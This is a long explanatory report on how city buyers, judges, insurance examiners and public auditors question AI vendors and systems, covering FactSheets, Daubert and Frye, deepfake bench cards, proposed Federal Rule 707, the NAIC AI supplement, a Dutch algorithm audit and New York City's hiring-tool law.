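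Kuehnert and colleagues want cities to keep using the FactSheet. They think it works fairly well as a way to start a conversation, though it is a poor test of quality. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". This answer is almost worthless as evidence, but the buyer can follow up by asking who the reviewers are, how many decisions each one checks in an hour, and how often they overrule the system. In her summary, Dotan advises agencies not to expect vendors to reveal everything at once, and to judge a FactSheet by whether it contains enough to begin a discussion.

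Such discussions can produce results that a scoresheet would not. Johnson and colleagues report that one vendor of autonomous drones was open with a city about its product's limitations, and that the city then wrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate.

Some officials don't want technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city told Kuehnert and colleagues, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only how the product would solve the problem. That is sensible, and vendors' relatively full answers on intended use suit this official well. But a clear account of what a product is for doesn't show that it works. Software that misses half of a city's derelict buildings hasn't solved the city's problem, so even this official needs at least one figure for how often the product makes mistakes.

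The evidence that the FactSheet leads to better conversations is mostly anecdotal. A few officials described good exchanges, and one vendor said that sharing more had brought it more opportunities with state and local governments. Nobody compared vendors' first answers with the ones they gave after follow-up questions. The interviewees were also unusually committed to the form, since the researchers recruited them from people involved with the coalition. The researchers also volunteered there and partnered with its leaders. Even so, they advise the coalition not to award quality certificates based on FactSheets alone, and suggest that cities combine the form with independent audits, trials and tests of their own.

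The Federation of American Scientists also proposes that states require a fact sheet before they award or renew a contract. This would produce more forms but might not improve them much. Vendors must already submit a FactSheet to join the coalition or sell to its members, and half of them still reported no results. The content remains voluntary, so a state that wanted results would have to reject forms without them, or use legal powers to demand the underlying documents, as some regulators can.

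### Whether fuller answers come from better products

Kuehnert and colleagues did not check whether the products worked, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for a full answer from their study. The ratio is probably above 1, but a large company with a mediocre product may employ people to fill in forms, while a three-person company with an excellent one may leave half the boxes empty.

The scores also came from experts, and a city employee might learn less from the same answers or be more impressed by a confident one. All 39 vendors had chosen to take part in a scheme built around disclosure. Vendors that stayed out may well disclose less, although some may have stayed out simply because they did not want competitors to read their answers.

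The coalition could find out whether full answers predict good products. It has a registry of completed forms, and some of its hundreds of member agencies must have bought products listed there. Kuehnert and colleagues already suggest that agencies share their experiences as buyers. If agencies also recorded how often each product made mistakes, researchers could compare those error rates with the answers the vendor gave before the sale. The comparison would leave out products that no agency bought, but it would still be the first direct evidence.

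## Judges asking whether AI evidence is reliable

American judges have had a short list of questions about expert evidence since 1993, so researchers have had time to study how well non-experts use one. The list comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court made federal judges gatekeepers, who must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the results. It suggested four questions:

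- Has anyone tested the method in a way that could have shown it to be wrong?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Have other experts reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- Do experts in the field generally accept it?

The last question, whether a method is generally accepted, is older than the others. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court made general acceptance the only test, and some states, including Washington, still use it. The *Frye* test makes it hard to admit evidence from new methods, and would probably have kept DNA evidence out of court in its early years.

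Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. The party offering the testimony must show that it will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that the expert's methods are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. Since 2023, the rule's text has stated that the judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony meets all of these requirements.

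The *Daubert* list has no scoring or thresholds, so a judge who learns that a method is wrong 5 percent of the time must still decide whether that is good enough. A low error rate can also mislead. If facial recognition software wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000, a police search of 500,000 driving-licence photographs would be expected to produce about 50 false matches. The judge therefore needs to ask how many faces the software searched, a question the list doesn't include.

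### How well judges understand the questions

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges, randomly sampled to be nationally representative. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability (whether a test could prove a method wrong), and only 4 percent clearly understood error rates. The judges gave the most weight to general acceptance.

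So judges did worst on the two questions that bear most directly on whether a method works. The survey may understate their ability, since explaining a technical term to an interviewer is harder than following an expert's explanation in court. Relying on general acceptance is also fairly sensible for someone who can't evaluate the research, because it uses the judgment of people who can.

*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which judges read about a psychologist's research and decided whether to admit it. The experiment varied whether the research was sound or flawed and whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Only 17 percent of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and neither the study's quality nor its publication made a difference to their decisions. A decision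 to admit therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it was no indication of whether the study was sound.

Judges with scientific training did somewhat better than untrained judges. They gave higher ratings to the sound study and lower ratings to a study with a confound, a second difference between two groups that could explain the result. For example, if a vendor photographed all its derelict buildings in winter and all its well-kept ones in summer, its software might only have learned to recognise bare trees. But trained judges were no better at evaluating a study that lacked a control group. They might be no more suspicious of a claim that burglaries fell after a city installed AI cameras, if nobody had looked at similar cities without them. The researchers also did not assign the training at random, so the judges who had it may already have been more interested in science.

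Later work is not much more encouraging. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, describes a study by de Roo and colleagues in which judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers struggled to recognise flawed forensic reports and gave less scrutiny to reports from well-known institutions. Evidence from a well-known AI company might also get less scrutiny. The review also cites a national survey of judges by Garrett and colleagues that points to a need for more scientific education, but a survey can't show whether a course would improve rulings. Testing that would require a trial in which some judges took the course first and all of them then ruled on the same sound and flawed studies.

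The *Daubert* questions changed what happens in court. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* summarises Dixon and Gill's 2001 study of published opinions. The chance that a reliability issue would arise rose from between 68 and 71 percent in the four years before *Daubert* to between 76 and 89 percent in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find experts unreliable. They became more demanding, but they may have turned away good evidence along with the bad.

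The exact wording of the list may not matter much. Cheng and Yoon (2005) compared states that used *Frye* with states that used *Daubert* by looking at how often defendants moved their cases to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If *Daubert* were much stricter in practice, defendants in *Frye* states should have moved their cases more often, but Cheng and Yoon found no evidence that they did.

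### The bench cards

The bench cards from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute are a newer list, written for AI. They first appeared in 2025, and the National Center for State Courts' *TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts* dates the latest version to September 2026. One card is for acknowledged AI evidence, where the party offering it admits using AI, for example to sharpen a photograph or reconstruct a car accident. The other is for unacknowledged AI evidence, where one side presents something as genuine and the other says AI may have made or altered it.

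According to NCSC, the questions on both cards cover the source of the evidence, its chain of custody (who has held it since), its metadata (information stored in a file about when and how someone made it) and its verification. A judge can assess part of each subject alone:

| Subject | What a judge can assess alone | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who made the recording, on what device, and whether that person will testify | Whether the file really came from that device |
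| Chain of custody | Who has had the file, and whether there are gaps | Whether anyone altered it during a gap |
| Metadata | Whether the date and device fit the witness's story | Whether someone forged the metadata |
| Verification of a recording | Whether a second camera or a phone record agrees with it | Whether signs in the file suggest that AI made it |
| Verification of an AI tool | Whether anyone independent has tested it | Whether the test was sound and resembles this case |

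The judge mostly asks ordinary questions about people and documents, which will remain more useful than questions about how a video looks as fakes improve. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* discusses *Mendones*, a California case in which a party submitted a fake video. The court caught the fake because it was made with obsolete technology. A better fake would look right, but whoever submitted it would still have to say where it came from, and lying under oath is a crime.

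*Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025) reports three questions that Maura Grossman, a researcher on electronic evidence, suggests judges can ask themselves. Does the evidence seem suspiciously perfect? Has the original file or device gone missing? If so, is the party's account of what happened to it far-fetched? The second and third questions are good ones because someone with a genuine recording will usually still have the phone, or an ordinary reason for not having it. The first is riskier because genuine evidence is sometimes very good, and a careful forger could make a fake that is only moderately incriminating.

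A party can also falsely claim that real evidence is fake. In *Huang v. Tesla*, another California case that Runyon describes, the court rejected a challenge to a video because the challenge rested on a vague possibility that the video was a deepfake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, has a working draft that would apply this approach generally. A party that alleged a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the allegation. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. The current standard is lower, and a witness who says he recognises the people in a video may be enough to get it before the jury.

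A Justice Department representative asked how anyone could make the first showing if deepfakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, answered that the showing could rest on circumstantial evidence, such as which device held the file. This is another reason to think questions about source and custody matter most.

The committee hasn't proposed this rule, partly because few judges have needed it. Of 931 federal trial judges who answered a survey, 15 had handled a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The survey covers only evidence that someone challenged, so it can't show how many deepfakes went unnoticed. One respondent described a defendant who had fabricated a recording that led to another person's indictment.

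Nobody seems to have tested whether judges rule more accurately with the bench cards. Chen's *AI in Court* describes what may be the closest work, a series of mock trials in New Zealand in which real judges heard senior lawyers and expert witnesses argue over whether to admit evidence from AI systems. The trials explored legal arguments, but researchers could use the same format to test a card by giving it to half the judges at random.

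### An AI-enhanced video

In *State v. Puloka*, a 2024 murder case in Washington State, the defence wanted to show the jury a phone video that AI software had sharpened. Such software learns to predict sharp images from blurred ones by training on many pairs of the two. If it makes each frame four times as wide and four times as high, the new frame has 16 times as many pixels, so the software has to supply at least 15 of every 16.

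Older software also adds pixels when it enlarges a picture, but it typically averages the pixels nearby, which produces a smooth image with little new detail. AI software adds the detail that usually appeared in similar images. If most of the blurred hands in its training data held phones, it might draw a phone in the hand of a man who was holding a gun.

Guidance from the National Center for State Courts (2024) quotes the objection in *Puloka* that AI enhancement is "not acceptable to the forensic video community" because it can change the meaning of parts of a video. The judge applied *Frye*, found no evidence that the relevant experts generally accepted the method, and excluded the enhanced video. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) discussed the case when it considered whether federal courts needed a new rule.

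The judge decided the matter by asking whether the relevant experts generally accepted the software. Answering that did not require understanding how the software worked, but it did require choosing the right group of experts. Video producers may be happy with software that produces a convincing picture, while forensic analysts need to know what the camera recorded.

The other *Daubert* questions would have been harder to answer. To learn the error rate, someone would have to film scenes with known details, blur the footage, run it through the software, and count how often the software changed something important, such as the object in a person's hand. A judge could ask for such a test but would probably need an expert to say whether the scenes were similar enough to the shooting.

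A judge could also ask whether the detail that matters is visible in the original, so that the party has to say what the enhancement adds. If the detail is visible, the jury can watch the original. Otherwise, the software may have invented it. The question won't settle every case, because brightening a dark video can reveal detail that the camera did record, and an expert may have to explain which kind of processing the software performed.

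In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case from the same year, a witness had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculation of a financial loss. He couldn't remember what he had typed. The court asked Copilot a calculation question of its own on three computers and got three slightly different answers. This court also applied *Frye* and found no evidence of general acceptance. Any judge can repeat a question this way without expert help. The check can expose an unreliable chatbot but can't show that one is reliable, since a chatbot may give the same wrong answer every time.

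### Proposed Rule 707

In both cases, an expert witness relied on the software, so the court could apply its usual test for expert evidence. Federal courts have less guidance when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. For example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

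The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would require AI output to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee published a draft in August 2025 and received 59 written comments. Three supported the draft as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. In May 2026, the committee decided not to go ahead for the time being.

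The rule is not in force, and the committee has not sent its revised draft out for public comment. It planned to discuss the draft with technical experts and lawyers at a symposium in October 2026. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

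The notes to the revised draft include a question protocol, which is more demanding than most of those that cities use. A judge would usually consider:

1. whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
2. whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
3. what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
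4. whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to it;
5. whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the system works.

Most of these questions are requests for evidence. A judge can handle much of the last three alone, because they concern what evidence exists and who has seen it, but will usually need an expert for the first two. For example, a facial recognition system that does well on passport photographs may do badly on security footage taken at night, and a judge may not know how much the lighting matters.

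The notes also explain how to treat a missing answer, which question protocols rarely do. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. The party offering it can still get it admitted by having an expert explain how the developer trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system rarely makes mistakes. This exception is sensible because people can measure how often a large AI model's answers are right, even though nobody fully understands how it reaches particular ones.

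#### Arguments over the rule

The main argument for the rule is that unexamined AI evidence is already reaching courts. A federal defender told the committee that her colleagues were seeing it, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the same in their comments. One example concerned Cellebrite, software that police use to extract data from phones. Presenting a copy of a suspect's messages may not require an expert. But if the software also analyses the messages to identify the suspect's key contacts, it is doing an analyst's job. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, said a judge could now admit the software's conclusion through a witness with no expertise.

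LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. This is right when an expert testifies, but the proposal concerns cases in which none does. The Justice Department argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. But judges won't use this power if they don't notice the problem, and the studies of judges' scientific reasoning suggest that many won't.

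The Justice Department also considers the rule premature because it believes parties are not yet offering AI evidence without experts. The defenders' examples show that at least some parties are. Nobody seems to have counted how many, and the survey of federal judges doesn't help because it was about deepfakes.

Other critics feared that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that it would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, and several comments warned that it would let parties introduce AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The committee still took the worry seriously, and under its revised draft a party would ordinarily need an expert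 to show that the system was reliable and could use other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

The hardest objection to answer is that the rule could cover too much. The first draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, which could include emails and faxes. The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That could include much ordinary software. The draft exempts facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps, but the Justice Department thinks judges would apply that exemption inconsistently.

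The gap seems real, and the revised draft addresses most of the objections, but not the one about scope. If the committee shelves the draft, judges can still ask the five questions of anyone who offers AI evidence.

### What an opposing party adds

A judge also hears from an opposing party who wants to find the weakest answer, while a city buying software hears mainly from the vendor, who wants to make the sale. In *Puloka* the judge didn't have to know that forensic analysts distrust AI enhancement, because the prosecution had a strong reason to bring it up. The opposing party can demand documents, cross-examine witnesses and call its own experts. The party offering the evidence has the burden of proof, so a vague answer can lose the argument, whereas a vendor who writes "high accuracy" on a form may still get the contract.

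Attorneys' motive to find problems in evidence is only useful if they can recognise those problems. In 2009 Kovera and McAuliff reported a similar experiment with attorneys, who read about an expert's study and decided whether to try to have it excluded. The study's validity had no effect on their decisions. An attorney who doesn't notice that a study lacks a control group won't mention it to the judge, even if doing so would help the client.

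AI evidence is also harder to challenge than a human expert's testimony. A lawyer can ask an expert why she ignored an inconvenient fact, but the Advisory Committee points out that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. The nearest substitute is to run the system again with different inputs, and the opposing party needs access to it to do that. The draft notes to Rule 707 mention research licences for this reason.

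Testing whether AI evidence is reliable costs money. The National Center for State Courts warned in its 2024 guidance that disputes over fabricated evidence could become battles between experts, raising costs and widening the gap between parties who can afford justice and those who can't. When only one side has an expert, the judge may hear a confident account of the software's accuracy and no informed criticism, and so depend on self-disclosure almost as much as the city does.

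A judge can partly address this problem by appointing a neutral expert under Federal Rule 706, though in most civil cases the parties have to share the fee. In Runyon (2025), *AI evidence in jury trials*, the California judge Erica Yew suggests courts could keep a group of AI experts on retainer, as some do for mental competency hearings. This would help both the judge and the poorer party, but someone would have to fund it, and a single neutral expert could make a mistake that no one else is there to point out.

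Another option is to make the party that offers AI evidence pay to prove its reliability, as the revised Rule 707 ordinarily would. This protects a defendant who can't afford to challenge a police department's software, but it hurts a tenant who wants to use an AI analysis against a large landlord and has no money for an expert. Courts could reduce this burden by accepting published independent tests of widely used systems, so that each party wouldn't have to pay for a new test.

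When police apply for a search or arrest warrant, the judge normally hears only from them, often in a hurry. The National Center for State Courts' *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* is a third bench card for these cases, and the center gives facial recognition as an example of the tools involved. With no opposing party to challenge the evidence, the judge has to question it, and can start by asking how many faces the software searched and what other evidence links the suspect to the crime. If the software searched 500,000 faces and there is no other evidence, the match is probably one of many false ones.

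## Regulators and auditors who can demand proof

A city can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't answer its questions, but it can't force the vendor to answer. Insurance regulators have more power. An insurer needs a state's permission to do business there, and state law lets examiners inspect its records. The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, the NAIC's draft set of questionnaires, is meant for use alongside those examinations. (The NAIC called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until July 2026, when it changed the name to reduce confusion about its purpose.)

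Even so, an insurer can answer most of the supplement by describing its own policies, so what an examiner learns about how the systems behave depends largely on the examiner's follow-up requests.

### The four exhibits

The supplement consists of four questionnaires, Exhibits A to D. In Exhibit A of version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) introduced at the end of August, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses and how many it recently added in each of 13 areas of business, from marketing to reinsurance. It also counts the models that directly affect customers and those that could materially affect its finances. It lists its models and rates how risky each one is.

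An examiner can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk work. This saves everyone time, but the decision depends on the insurer's own count. If an insurer leaves out a model that helps decide claims, the examiner may never send the questions that would have exposed it. The examiner can check the list of models against other records, such as the insurer's payments to software companies.

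Exhibit B covers governance, and the examiner can choose between two forms. In the narrative form, the insurer describes who oversees its AI, how it tests systems, and whether the testers are independent of the developers. In the checklist form, the insurer gives the document and page where its policy covers each of 16 subjects, such as customer complaints and data privacy.

The checklist is easier to compare across insurers, and an examiner can check whether a listed policy exists. But having a policy on complaints doesn't show that anyone reads them. The narrative form leaves room to describe what people do, though a skilled writer can complete it without doing so. An examiner with limited time could use the checklist to find gaps, then interview the staff responsible for carrying out the policies.

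Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model. Two of the best are short and cover when the insurer last tested the model and whether any regulator has taken action over it. An examiner can check the second answer with colleagues in other states. The question about how the insurer tests for accuracy and unfair discrimination is weaker, because the insurer only has to "discuss" its testing. It could complete the exhibit without saying how often the model is wrong, much as half of the vendors did on the voluntary FactSheet.

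In a letter included in NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) asked for an "outcome-focused" tool. An error rate would be an obvious outcome to include.

Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, including criminal convictions, social media and aerial photographs, and has a row for others. The insurer explains how its models use each type and where the data comes from, and leaves the row blank if they don't use it. A blank beside "facial recognition" could therefore mean that the insurer doesn't use such data or that nobody filled in the row. A box for "no" would remove the doubt and make a false denial easier to prove.

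### How insurers decide which models are risky

The insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk" in Exhibit C, so it partly controls which models the examiner asks about. Version 5.0 limits this control in two ways.

Under one change, the examiner can set the materiality threshold or let the insurer use its own and explain it. The threshold is the amount of money above which a problem would alter the examiner's view of the insurer's finances. Suppose a large insurer sets its threshold at $10 million, and its claims software underpays 20,000 customers by $300 each. The total is $6 million, so the insurer could treat the error as immaterial, although it would matter a great deal to the customers. Exhibit A helps here because it has separate columns for models that affect customers, whatever the sums involved.

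The other change is a new emphasis on inherent risk, the risk before counting any safeguards. An insurer might otherwise rate a claims model as low-risk because an employee reviews its decisions. The model would then stay out of Exhibit C, and the examiner might never ask whether the employee catches any mistakes.

Exhibit A still groups generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, with agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. A chatbot that answers common questions therefore counts the same as an agent that approves and pays claims, so the examiner has to read the insurer's description of each use to tell them apart.

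### The pilot in 12 states

NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), the plan for the trial, lists ten participating states. California and Louisiana joined later, and the pilot officially began in March 2026. The states' regulators held near-weekly calls and received training on data science and governance.

Some states added the exhibits to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as separate questionnaires. States could also change the questions. Minutes of a June meeting from the NAIC (2026) show that some states had by then sent Exhibits A or B and were reading the answers, and at least one had reached Exhibit C. Others hadn't sent anything because they were waiting for an examination to begin.

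Insurance trade groups objected to the pilot before it started. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) describes a joint letter in which they complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no fixed length, and could lead to penalties. They wanted companies to take part voluntarily and regulators to use the answers only to improve the tool.

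Under the NAIC's plan, the pilot would end in September 2026 and state confidentiality rules would protect the answers. The plan did not limit the use of those answers to improving the tool, and it left states free to take other regulatory action on AI. *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, therefore described a pilot request as, in effect, an early examination that might influence later ones.

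Compulsory participation helps research because volunteers tend to be companies with little to hide. But an insurer that fears a penalty will have its lawyers write the answers, and regulators will learn less about whether the questions work. The states could have required insurers to take part and still promised not to penalise honest answers during the pilot.

#### What insurers asked for and what they got

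In July 2026, the ACLI sent the NAIC detailed comments on the version used in the pilot. Version 5.0 appeared about six weeks later, and the regulators had accepted many of the smaller requests but few of the large ones:

| ACLI's request | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Remove legal and compliance systems, and systems used by insurance agents, from the areas listed in Exhibit A | Removes both areas |
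| Define "AI model" | Adds a definition |
| Limit "other" areas to those that could affect customers or finances | Adopts nearly the same wording |
| Narrow the definition of "AI system" to exclude fixed formulas | Keeps a broad definition |
| Leave out generalized linear models | Includes them, in separate columns |
| Abolish Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk models | Keeps it, without that limit |

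The dispute over generalized linear models matters most, because insurers have long used them to set prices. In a typical model, the insurer multiplies a basic premium by a factor for each characteristic of the customer. If the basic premium for a car is $1,000, and the factors are 1.5 for drivers under 25 and 1.2 for a particular postcode, a driver under 25 in that postcode pays $1,800. Anyone with the formula can see how much each characteristic changes the price.

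The ACLI argued that such models are transparent, that insurers and regulators understand them well, and that including them would add a lot of paperwork for little benefit. A representative of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies had already asked in June whether the tool would cover predictive and rules-based models. Coral Manning, the Wisconsin regulator presenting the pilot, replied that the states were still collecting comments and would consider specific wording if companies submitted it.

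Version 5.0 answers that linear models can also discriminate unfairly and need oversight. This seems right. The formula shows that people in one postcode pay 20 percent more, but it doesn't show whether the postcode is a proxy for race. The ACLI also cited an analysis by the European Union's insurance supervisor, which concluded that the risks of linear models come mainly from governance and business practices rather than from the type of model. But Exhibits B and C largely cover both, so that finding is a reason to include linear models.

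The ACLI's argument about paperwork is stronger. An insurer may have dozens of simple pricing models that regulators already review when it files its rates. Version 5.0 partly addresses this by counting linear models separately, so an examiner who sees only linear models in Exhibit A can choose to stop there. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* describes the September changes as broadening the pilot, although the earlier definition of an AI system already covered any machine-based system that makes predictions.

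#### What the pilot could measure

The NAIC wanted to learn whether the tool helps insurers explain their governance and helps regulators understand it. It asked both groups for their opinions, through the states' regular calls and a survey of the companies. This is a good way to find confusing questions. For example, companies reported that they didn't know what "material financial impact" meant, and version 5.0 has a new definition. A Florida regulator said the pilot had been effective because the states worked closely together, but that is little evidence of whether the questions work.

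The pilot could not show whether insurers with better answers have better AI systems, because the plan did not include independent tests of the systems. States also asked different questions in different settings, which makes it hard to compare insurers across states. Where several insurers belonged to one group, states coordinated to avoid sending duplicate requests. This spared the companies work, but regulators lost a simple way to spot possible problems by checking whether answers to the same question differed.

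Regulators could still run a better test, because they can see the confidential answers and demand the underlying records. A few states could take a random sample of claims from each insurer in the pilot, ask experienced claims adjusters to decide them again without seeing the original result, and count the software's mistakes. If insurers with fuller answers in Exhibit C also had fewer mistakes, examiners would have much more reason to rely on the exhibit.

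The NAIC planned to publish version 6.0 for comment in October and to consider version 7.0 for adoption at its Fall National Meeting. The press does not seem to have reported the result by 4 December.

Two of the pilot states have also started their own projects. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California has sent insurers a separate survey, due on 30 December, to help it decide whether customers need more protection. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Connecticut has proposed that insurers test these systems continually and be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI. The Connecticut proposal goes further because an insurer that has to run tests will have results for an examiner to inspect.

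### Asking for proof that a safeguard works

In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, spoke to the NAIC working group that oversees the supplement. According to the NAIC minutes, he said the most consistent answer he gets to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop, meaning a person takes part in the decision. He had mostly heard this in conversation and had seen little documentation. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such answers, so this is one well-placed person's impression.

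If nearly every insurer gives this answer, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The answer also covers very different arrangements. An employee who reviews 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve almost everything. Imsirovic said a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the software's result.

He suggested that insurers should be able to show their safeguards operating:

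| Safeguard | Common answer | Proof that it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | "A human is in the loop" | A case in which a person changed the result or stopped the process |
| Monitoring | "We track performance on a dashboard" | What the company did when the dashboard showed a problem |
| Control of vendors | "Our contracts cover AI" | A vendor's update that the company noticed and tested |
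| Ability to stop an agent | "We have a kill switch" | A record of using or testing it, and of returning to a safe version |

These are evidence requests. An insurer whose reviewers approve everything will struggle to produce a case in which one of them objected.

A single case proves little if the insurer can choose it. Suppose an insurer's software decides 10,000 claims in a year and gets 500 wrong. A careless reviewer catches ten errors. The insurer can then show the examiner ten genuine cases in which a person overruled the software, even though 490 wrong decisions reached customers.

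The examiner should therefore ask how many decisions the reviewers saw and how many they overruled, then check a random sample of those they approved. In this example, about five in every 100 approved decisions would be wrong. If the reviewer had caught 450 of the errors, the figure would be about one in 200. Another method is to slip some deliberately wrong decisions into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they approve. This test is more reliable than the overrule rate, since a low rate can mean either that reviewers are careless or that the software is very good.

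Proof can also go out of date without any change to the model. Imsirovic described tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI models did 59 percent better at simulated cyberattacks when given ten times as much computation, with no retraining. Similarly, an insurer could give a claims model new tools or permission to make payments while the name and version number in Exhibit C stayed the same. An examiner should ask what the system is allowed to do and when the insurer last changed that.

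### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

Public auditors can go further and examine a system themselves. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the country's central government, assessed algorithms that agencies were already using. Its criteria, published the year before, covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls, such as those on who can log in and change the software. Ethical questions were part of all four areas.

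Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police did not check for bias in their software that predicted where and when crime was likely. The office responsible for identity documents used an algorithm to assess the quality of passport photographs but could not verify the results itself. That office and the government's migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without properly agreeing who was responsible for what.

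An agency would be unlikely to volunteer answers like these on a form. If an official had asked the identity office "Does your algorithm work?", the staff could have said yes in good faith, because their supplier had presumably told them so. The auditors in effect asked "How do you know?", and the office had no good answer. An insurance examiner could ask the same question of an insurer that buys its claims software.

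The Court of Audit didn't choose the nine algorithms at random, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms were deficient. Most of the requirements concern whether an agency has its system under control, so a pass doesn't mean that the algorithm is accurate or makes good decisions.

Inspection is also slow, so to cover many systems the Court of Audit had to go back to asking questions and relying on the answers. Its 2024 follow-up, *Focus on AI in central government*, surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5 percent appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. Surveys and inspections work well together if auditors use the survey answers to choose which systems to inspect and also inspect a few that raised no concerns.

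### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to get proof by requiring employers to publish a standard statistic. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

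The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20 and 15 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

A fixed statistic makes tools easier to compare, but it covers only one kind of failure. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 but would be useless for finding good employees. The law doesn't require results by age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

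For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit results for 18 employers and notices to candidates for 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result.

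Here too, silence is hard to interpret, because an employer that wants to avoid attention can currently say nothing. The city could reduce this problem by requiring every large employer to file a short statement, including those that use no hiring software.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two about these tools in about two years. Rejected candidates seldom know that software scored them, so the low number is unsurprising. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about making a complaint, 75 percent of the calls did not reach the right department.

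The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. A second, independent check of a sample is called a back-check. This one exposed a problem with the regulator as well as with the companies. If most of the 17 were real violations, the department's review had missed nearly all of them.

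### Legal power, independent checks and penalties

| | Who can compel an answer | Who checks it | What follows from a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance supplement | State regulators | The examiner, but the supplement has no set procedure for doing so | Possible penalties under state law; the supplement adds none |
| Dutch audit | The Court of Audit, for government bodies | Its own auditors | Public criticism and questions from parliament |
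| Local Law 144 | The city, for employers that use the tools | An auditor whom the employer hires, and then the city | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |

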